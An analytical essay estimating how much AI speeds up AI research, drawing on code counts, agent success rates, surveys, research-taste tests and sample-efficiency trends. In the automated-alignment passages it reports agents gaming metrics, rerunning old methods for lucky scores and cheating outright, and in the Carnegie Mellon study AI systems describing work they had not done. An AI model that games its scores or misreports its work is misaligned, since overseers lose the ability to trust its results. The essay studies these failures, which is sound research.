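A company can count its code without asking anyone to work without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the eight-fold rise in merged code, meaning code accepted into a company's shared codebase. Compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, merged code per person was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

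It is tempting to treat this as an eight-fold speed-up in coding and apply the arithmetic of the 40-hour week from the first section. Let s be the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI, and g the coding speed-up. If each piece of research still needs the same amount of code and the same amount of everything else, then

researcher uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes 8 times faster (g = 8), coding time falls from 0.5 to 0.0625 of the original total. The work then takes 0.5625 of the original time, an uplift of 1.78. At g = 20 the uplift is 1.90, and it can never exceed 2 because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

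Under this fixed recipe, though, code output can't have risen eight-fold. A researcher who completes 1.78 times as many pieces of research, each with the same amount of code, writes 1.78 times as much code. Even instant coding would only double it. If Anthropic's people merged eight times as much code, either each piece of research now comes with far more code or the lines themselves have changed. An eight-fold rise in code output therefore can't be treated as an eight-fold rise in coding speed.

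### Merging eight times as much code

In July 2026 Kwa worked out what the code count implies for researcher uplift and concluded that it is probably above 2. The simplest version of the calculation treats research output as a product of code and other work:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Extra code always increases research output here, but with diminishing returns. If code rises eight-fold, other work stays constant and s is one half, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

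It is uncertain how far extra code can replace other work, so Kwa let the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, σ, vary. This is different from the elasticity between labour and computing power. When σ is zero, the fixed recipe applies. When σ is high, a researcher can make up for less thinking or writing with more code, for instance by running a quick test of an idea instead of arguing about whether it would work. Kwa also assumed that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. The same formulas then apply to both questions, and the table shows the results for a job that was half coding.

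| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster | Code output in that case | Uplift if code output is 8 times higher | Coding speed-up that this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 times | Impossible | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4.2 times | 2.75 | 23 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8 times | 2.83 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 14 times | 2.91 | 4.8 |

If we know the coding speed-up, the uplift could still be anywhere from 1.78 to 4.5, depending on a number nobody has measured. Knowing the code output instead puts the uplift at about 2.8 in every row where that output is possible.

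If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will write eight times as much only if coding has become extraordinarily fast. A 23-fold speed-up in coding would explain the increase, and researchers would then spend only 17% of their time on code, leaving many hours for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, they move most of their time into coding, and a speed-up of less than five is enough to explain the increase. The estimate of overall research speed is similar in both cases, because the larger coding speed-up comes with less time spent coding. Kwa points out that this close match is partly luck, because the effects cancel most exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here.

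Kwa then assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for large experiments, than with low-stakes code. That lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. If AI also made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the simple version would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### What the extra code is worth

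Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Kwa lists several ways it could fail.

Code output can overstate uplift if AI pads its code with extra lines. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting by a factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, reduces Anthropic's eight-fold increase in code output per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem much wordier. But Kwa concedes that padding could grow as people have less time to read what AI writes.

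Some of the code may also do new things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such work can be a rational choice, because a job that would take 25 hours by hand but takes one with AI only has to be worth one hour of ordinary work. The Decoder reports a similar case at Anthropic, where Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on them, so that figure overstates their value.

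Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, objected that ordinary amounts of padding and low-value work are enough, in combination, to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after correcting for that is worth very little, there is still roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6.

These corrections matter because Kwa infers the value of the code from the fact that researchers choose to produce it. That inference assumes they use their time well, but they may write code because it has become fun or because colleagues can see it. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the assumption, since its developers used AI on tasks where it slowed them down, although they had less practice with it than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also counts everyone who has merged code in the past year, including people who build products,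 whose extra output may not speed up research.

The result also depends on the coding share. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked found reasonable, and acknowledged substantial uncertainty. With an eight-fold increase in code, the simple formula gives 2.3 if coding was 40% of the job and 2 if it was a third. Records of how people spent their work time before 2025 would therefore help more than a better estimate of σ.

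Counting experiments would measure research more directly than counting code. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, found that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum reader of the November report described code per contributor as rising about eight-fold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If that is right, most of the extra code isn't turning into extra experiments. A chip shortage or a move to larger experiments could cause this, so a flat count doesn't prove that research has stopped speeding up. It does make the fixed recipe look more realistic than the code count alone would suggest.

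### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents complete the work researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

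An agent's success rate limits how much it can speed up research, but doesn't determine the speed-up by itself. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails. The expected human time is the time spent briefing the agent and checking its work, plus three hours multiplied by the chance of failure.

| Time to brief and check | Task speed-up at 23% success | Task speed-up at 46% success |
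|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 30 minutes | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 1 hour | 0.91 | 1.15 |

Someone who needed an hour to brief and check the agent would have lost time by delegating such tasks in March but saved some by October. The speed-up depends as much on checking time as on the success rate, but OpenAI's headline figures don't include checking time. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

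With no checking, a 79% success rate would allow a 4.8-fold speed-up and a 25% rate only a 1.3-fold one. If a researcher divides the day equally between those two kinds of work, the bottleneck formula limits the combined speed-up to 2.1, because the work that agents do badly soon fills most of the day. OpenAI made the same point in September when it warned that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its figures for agents.

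The table can also understate AI's help because it gives no credit for failed attempts that leave useful code behind, or for successes that needed a little steering. Steering is common; OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's methods add further uncertainty to these figures. In September, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI also cautions that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate (Infobae, 2026). The direction of that bias is unknown. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents were likely to fail, which would inflate the rise, or they may have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would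 hide some of it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that forecasters overrate AI at real research. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and that Google's reach it at about nine minutes. An 80% time horizon estimated from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap comes from different units, because METR measures its tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. The rest of the gap is a good reason not to convert a benchmark time horizon directly into research speed. But 80% is a demanding standard for estimating research speed, because an agent that fails half the time still saves hours if a researcher can spot the failures quickly.

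Usage figures are easier to misread. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Agent time is an input, and much of it goes on failed attempts, waiting and work that nobody would have paid a person to do. It would therefore be wrong to add the human's own day and conclude that each researcher did the work of 4.1.

### Combining the proxies into a range

A forecaster who wants to combine these proxies into one range must first choose a single quantity, place and date. The natural quantity is how much more value researchers produce with AI than with no AI. Anthropic in the spring of 2026 is a good example because it has both a staff survey and a code count.

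Each proxy must then be converted to that quantity. The Anthropic survey gave an estimate of 4, which falls to 2.7 when divided by 1.5, the error METR found in 2025. Staff may have been thinking of speed rather than value when they answered, as METR suspects of Anthropic's surveys. METR's own respondents gave 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, so correcting for this would divide the estimate by a further 1.5 to 2.1, giving 1.3 to 1.8. The full range is therefore 1.3 to 2.7, depending on whether the second correction applies.

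The upper end of the estimate from the code count is 2.8, from Kwa's simple calculation. Combining Rush's 2.5-fold increase in real code with a coding share of 40% gives the lower end, 1.4. Results from returning developers in METR's late-2025 trial give a rough floor of 1.2, though for earlier models and a different kind of work. OpenAI's completion rates come from another company and a later month, so they serve only as a check.

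| Proxy | Reported figure | Researcher uplift after conversion | Likely direction of remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Too high |
| Anthropic code count | 8 | 1.4 to 2.8 | Too high, unless AI also helps a lot outside coding |
| METR trial, returning developers | 1.22 | At least 1.2 | Too low |
| OpenAI completion rate, two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | Up to 1.9 on such tasks | Too low, because partial help doesn't count |

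Averaging these rows would be a mistake because their biases differ. The survey and the code count agree well, but both go up when AI leads people to do work of little value, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The trial and the completion rate miss some of AI's help, so they are more useful for ruling out low values than high ones. A reasonable range from all four is 1.4 to 2.7, with a middle value near 2. This range reflects a judgement about the biases and is not a confidence interval.

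To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which overall speed rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power stays the same. An uplift of 1.4 to 2.7 then makes research 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The stricter rule in the first section's table, where scarce chips halve the gain, gives 1.1 to 1.3. Across both rules, the estimate is that AI made research at Anthropic 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast that spring.

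In April, Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of its progress, which fits the whole range. OpenAI's trade-off question provides a second outside check. By Greenblatt's rule, a team that would give up 30% of its computing power to keep its agents values them at a 1.17-fold gain in research speed, and one that would give up 40% of its people values the agents at 1.32-fold at most. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, which thezvi gives as about 2 with an interval of 1.3 to 3, can be higher without contradicting these figures because it is for a later date and counts faster progress from every cause.

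Changes over time are often more trustworthy than levels, because a constant bias cancels out. If METR's respondents overstate their uplift by the same factor for every year, their true uplift still rose by half between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's code per person rose 3.2-fold in the two quarters to mid-2026, which implies a 1.8-fold rise in uplift under the simple formula. A 1.8-fold rise is suspiciously large for half a year, and it would be too high if padding or trivial work had grown along with output. Repeating the same survey with the same people, as METR hopes to do, would make such comparisons more reliable.

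The last step is to match the number to the input a model requires. The AI Futures Model takes an estimate of today's coding speed-up. Anthropic's code count doesn't provide one, because an eight-fold increase in output is compatible with a speed-up of 5 or 23. Entering 8 assumes that σ is exactly 1 and that every extra line is as good as the old ones.

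## Estimating research taste from indirect tests

The AI Futures Model also requires a value for AI's research taste, which can't be measured by counting code or completed tasks. Taste combines several skills that researchers could test one at a time. Someone with good taste proposes ideas worth trying and ranks them before anyone knows the results. They also design experiments that distinguish good ideas from bad ones, interpret the results correctly, and know when to stop. An AI could be good at some of these skills and poor at others, and most existing tests cover only one or two.

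### Why a track record isn't enough

Taste is hard to judge from how someone's choices turned out. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that good outcomes are rare and come long after the idea. They also depend partly on luck. Suppose 30% of one researcher's projects succeed and 10% of another's, a threefold difference in taste. After ten projects each, the weaker researcher will have at least as many successes about one time in five. If each project takes four months, ten take more than three years, by which time any AI model in the comparison would be long out of date.

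Asking experts to judge ideas in advance is quicker, but experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they had different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. In another 17%, someone had misread the proposal. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but the first two kinds are disagreements about taste, which only running the research could settle.

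### Choosing between proposals

Baig and colleagues turned these judgements into a test for AI. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after the discussion. The test uses only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers made the same choice on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

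Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. One reason to think Fable 5 did more than guess is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It rose by the same 12 points in a second version of the test, where the model rated one proposal at a time.

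General capability is a poor guide to a model's score on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both performed near chance on TASTE. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator thezvi, similarly found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants.

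However, TASTE may underrate the models. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60%, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tend to favour the more direct answer even though the instructions tell them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither people nor Fable 5 could form a considered opinion, because people had about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web.

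Errors in the experts' own choices have the opposite effect and make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose all the researchers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. To agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A model that matches their choices 60% of the time is then right about 64% of the time, so the true gap is 23 points instead of 17. But researchers in one field often share mistaken beliefs. In that case they agree more often than they are right, and a model's correct choice could be marked wrong.

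A better test would compare a model's choices with results. *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gather citations, which leading models predicted badly, but it cautions that citations may be a flawed proxy. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a more promising design, from medicinal chemistry. A model sees the information a drug project had at some point in the past, then predicts how compounds will behave and chooses between them. The test grades most of its answers against published findings, including later experiments that the model hasn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed near chance on TASTE, earned 58.2% of the available credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%.

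Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. Some of the credit on the chemistry test is for reading molecular structures and explaining evidence, and GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, did worse at selecting compounds than at either of these. The answers also come from published papers and patents, which a model may have memorized in training. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* described checking for this by giving the model a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much of the paper as it can. An AI laboratory could avoid the problem by building a similar test from its own unpublished experiments, though the test would cover only ideas that someone had thought worth trying.

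### Producing the idea or the experiment

It is easier to test how well models rank options than how well they invent them, because the options to be ranked already exist. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included harder tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

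The designs have improved, though. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is apparently set below what METR would find useful. The ratings are too coarse to give a rate of improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

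A test of whole projects gave similarly poor results in other sciences. Inc. Russia reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the requirements, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, usually because the system described work it hadn't done. Working longer didn't help, as DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on a problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

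The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. It shows how much original ideas contribute when anyone can test them cheaply. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher sorted the records by the source of their main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas a further 3-fold, and inventions a further 1.6-fold.

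In the contest, choosing and adapting known methods contributed far more to speed than invention did. But contest speed alone understates the value of the best inventions. One of them, a training method called Muon, was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Early contestants also had years of published research to catch up with, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention. Since then, about a third of the records have been inventions.

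Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four was an invention, and the researcher rated them all as shallow or moderate in depth. But four recent records picked at random would include no invention about one time in five, so the lack of inventions is only weak evidence that agents are less original. Nobody has published what the agents' runs cost or how many attempts failed, so we can't compare the cost of an agent's improvement with that of a person's. One agent did notice that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Finding it took careful interpretation, which a classification by originality doesn't measure.

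### Winning by trying more ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the poor scores above. Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, which are bad behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model on one GPU for about 30 minutes, and received a score before trying again.

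For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The agents also had many more attempts. Their best method for each failure was chosen from roughly 150, while the researchers supplied 30 ideas, about four per failure, and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03. The agents would then be expected to win even if their average idea were one and a half standard deviations worse than the average human idea.

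The study's best-known comparison also compares an average with a maximum. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and that people closed 20%. The 20% is the average of methods from six researchers, while the 85% is the agents' best method, averaged over several runs. Anthropic also says the agents beat the best human idea by 20%, which means that idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

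Still, the agents did more than guess repeatedly. They read each other's results, and in a single trial on sycophancy, removing their shared forum reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23% to 17%. Learning from failed attempts is also part of research taste. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. Chen and colleagues think this may mean that agents no longer need such guidance, but it could equally mean that the starting point matters little to anyone who can make dozens of corrections.

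Trials are cheap enough for laboratories to take this route often. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed people at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem with a clear score.

### When trials can replace taste

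How far trials can replace taste depends on how many a laboratory can afford and how well each one measures what it wants. A simple formula combines the two:

average gain = r × M(n)

Here n is the number of ideas tried, M(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n ideas lies above the mean, and r is the correlation between an idea's test score and its true value. The correlation is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

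| Ideas tried | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.53 |

Ten trials with a perfect test produce a larger gain than 150 trials with a test whose correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.2, 150 trials produce slightly less gain than two trials with a perfect test. Beyond a certain point, improving the test helps more than adding trials.

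The same formula applies to judgement without any trials. If a researcher's advance ranking of 150 ideas had a correlation of 0.5 with their actual quality, the top-ranked idea would be on average 1.32 standard deviations above the mean. Two perfect experiments on randomly chosen ideas would gain less than half as much. Taste therefore matters most when a laboratory can run only a few experiments.

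The agents' 150 training runs used about 75 GPU-hours per failure. One week-long experiment on 1,000 GPUs uses 168,000. No laboratory could run 150 experiments of that size just to find the best idea. A laboratory could test ideas on small models first, but some methods work only at large scale, so the correlation falls. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

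Trials on a large model can take little compute. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. The trials took little compute because the agent could change only the data for a short final stage of training. Redesigning the first stage would take much more.

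An unclear goal is harder to work around than a high price. People chose the benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' agents, usually three to five per failure, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one. When agents optimised just one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. Much of the research taste therefore came from the people who decided what to measure before the agents began.

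*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact where this went less smoothly. The agents often misunderstood the point of a task when they had a metric to improve, and sometimes cheated brazenly. Their logs were so long and full of jargon that researchers formed wrong impressions. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran an old method to try to get a higher score by chance.

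The formula treats r as fixed, but an agent that searches for high scores will find the metric's flaws along with good ideas, so r can fall as the number of trials rises. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could mislead people into trusting a dangerous AI, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. For questions like whether an AI is safe, more trials may only make a wrong answer look better supported.

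People can also supply the research taste while AI runs the experiments. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that laboratories can gain a lot by having AI write the code, monitor the runs and flag anomalies, so that researchers learn sooner whether an idea worked. Low scores for AI's taste therefore don't rule out a high acceleration factor today.

### Choosing a number for a forecast

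Forecasters have had to assign values to research taste without measuring it directly. *AI 2027* assumed that taste alone makes a company's best researchers about three times as productive as its median ones. It also assumed that the first superhuman coder would have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile. The later AI Futures Model uses a similar ratio of 3.7 between the 99.9th percentile and the median.

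In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect research taste to lag behind coding because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to grade than a choice of experiment. They forecast that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but progress on AI software only 5 times as fast, since people would still choose the experiments and wait for results. An AI that matched the best researchers in every respect, while working much faster and in many copies, would make software progress 25 times as fast.

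Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the missing skills. If it doesn't, they estimate that people working without AI help would need about four years to add them, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. They give a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, for example because researchers have to learn from much less data than coders do. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

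The ideas for reducing deception provide a rough check on the threefold gap. Six researchers' methods closed 20% of the safety gap on average, and the best closed perhaps 65%. Someone who always picked the best of the six would do about three times as well as someone who picked at random. Real researchers fall in between. If a median researcher captured 30% of the difference between an average pick and the best one, and a top researcher captured 75%, they would close 34% and 54% of the safety gap, so the top researcher would do only 1.6 times as well.

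Ranking is only one part of taste, and advantages in different parts could multiply. If they do, a researcher who was 1.3 times as good as the median at each of the five skills would be 3.7 times as good overall. An advantage of 1.1 in each would give 1.6, and 1.4 would give 5.4. Few people are outstanding at all five. A defensible range for the gap between median and best is about 1.5 to 5. Three is a reasonable middle value, but existing measurements don't make it much more likely than two or four.

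That range becomes much wider when a forecast goes beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as many doublings above the best human as the best human is above the median. If taste follows that definition, the ratio of the AI's taste to the median researcher's is the cube of the ratio of the best human's taste to the median researcher's.

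| Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | Superintelligent AI researcher's taste |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 3.7 | 51 |
| 5 | 125 |

The row for 3.7 gives an advantage close to the fifty-fold one that Kwa calculated from the AI Futures Model but could not check. If a forecaster's estimate of the human gap is uncertain by a factor of about three, the resulting estimate of superhuman taste is uncertain by a factor of 37.

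The tests suggest that current models are worse than experienced researchers at ranking proposals and at designing evaluations. On the AI Futures Model's scale, a model at the 25th percentile has a taste of about 0.75, and one at the 5th percentile about 0.5. Today's level of taste matters less, because placing a model anywhere between the 5th percentile and the median changes the input by no more than a factor of two. For work with a clear score and trials that take few resources, a forecaster should allow for more progress than these values imply, since agents can make up for poor ideas by testing many of them.

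TASTE can't yet supply the rate of improvement (m in the AI Futures Model). Its margin of error is ten points, so it could miss a real improvement between one model and the next. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 pairs. Even then, the result would measure agreement with experts, which a forecaster would have to convert into research progress.

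## Estimating sample efficiency without the developers' figures

AI's research taste may improve only as fast as AI learns from each experiment, so a forecast of self-acceleration needs an estimate of sample efficiency. Without the developers' data, outsiders have mostly estimated software efficiency instead.

### Less data, less computing power, fewer examples

Sample efficiency includes two abilities. The first is reaching the same skill in training after reading less text or attempting fewer tasks. The second is learning from a few examples while in use, with no change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 could already pick up a task this way, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Learning with less computing power counts as software efficiency, which a developer can improve without reducing the amount of data a model needs.

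Poor sample efficiency delays research more when feedback is slow. Suppose a laboratory can run twelve very large experiments a year. A system that needs 100 results to learn which changes work at that scale would take more than eight years, while one that needs ten would take ten months. Sample efficiency in training affects how many past projects a developer must collect to make a model good at research, and sample efficiency in use affects how many times an agent must fail on an unfamiliar project before it changes course.

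Developers currently make up for poor sample efficiency with computing power. According to the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, a model in the later stages of training may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. That many attempts are feasible for a coding exercise that a computer can grade in seconds, but not for a month-long training run.

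The same essay gives a good reason why the inefficiency often doesn't matter. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford a huge number of examples of any common task. Much of AI R&D consists of common tasks, including most coding and the monitoring of training runs, but few examples exist of a new research direction.

### A lifetime of words

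The usual way to show the gap between people and models is to count words. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. According to the essay, leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times that total.

This comparison is flawed partly because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. A model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and nobody knows how much of it a model would need to match one adult's knowledge. Learning to drive is a fairer comparison because the skill is roughly the same. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. The essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous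 16 years of experience count as training.

Counting words also leaves out what people see and touch. Including the senses raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could shrink the gap to around a thousandfold. According to the essay, this extra data can't be what makes people clever, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But blind and deaf people still learn a great deal through their other senses, so their intelligence doesn't justify counting words alone.

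Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. This counts against another objection, that evolution did people's early training for them. Evolution may have passed on better ways of learning, which would explain why people need so little data but wouldn't give AI the same advantage.

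Perhaps larger models would close the gap, since they learn more from each token. The essay tests this with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how a model's prediction error, or loss, depends on its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

loss = floor + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

When a developer divides its computing power optimally between N and D, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. This is far less than the factor of a thousand, so increasing model size alone won't make current methods as sample-efficient as people.

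The gap is therefore large, though its size is uncertain. Forecasters also need to know how quickly it is closing, which they can't learn from a single comparison.

### Looking for a trend in data use

A contest with a fixed amount of data could measure the trend in sample efficiency directly. The BabyLM Challenge, for example, has limited entrants to 100 million words or fewer, about what a child encounters. If the best score rises from year to year under the same limit, public methods are getting more out of the same text. The NanoGPT speedrun instead rewards shorter training time, so it measures software efficiency. Both contests involve small models and published methods, so neither shows how efficiently a leading laboratory uses trillions of tokens.

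*The sample efficiency black hole* infers the trend in sample efficiency from how quickly competitors catch up. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way. The essay therefore concludes that data has driven most progress, and doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. This is weak evidence, because methods also spread through papers and through staff who change jobs, and several laboratories can find the same improvement independently.

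### Subtracting compute from capability

To estimate software efficiency, researchers usually measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part they attribute to extra training compute, and credit the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Both estimates include every error in the other terms.

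Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the software. Models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models share data and methods, so comparing different sizes within a family gave an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

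| Family used to set k | k | Yearly gain in software efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

With a lower k, extra compute explains less of the growth in capability and software explains more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rose to ninefold a year when they followed the models with the best software for their time instead of the most capable ones.

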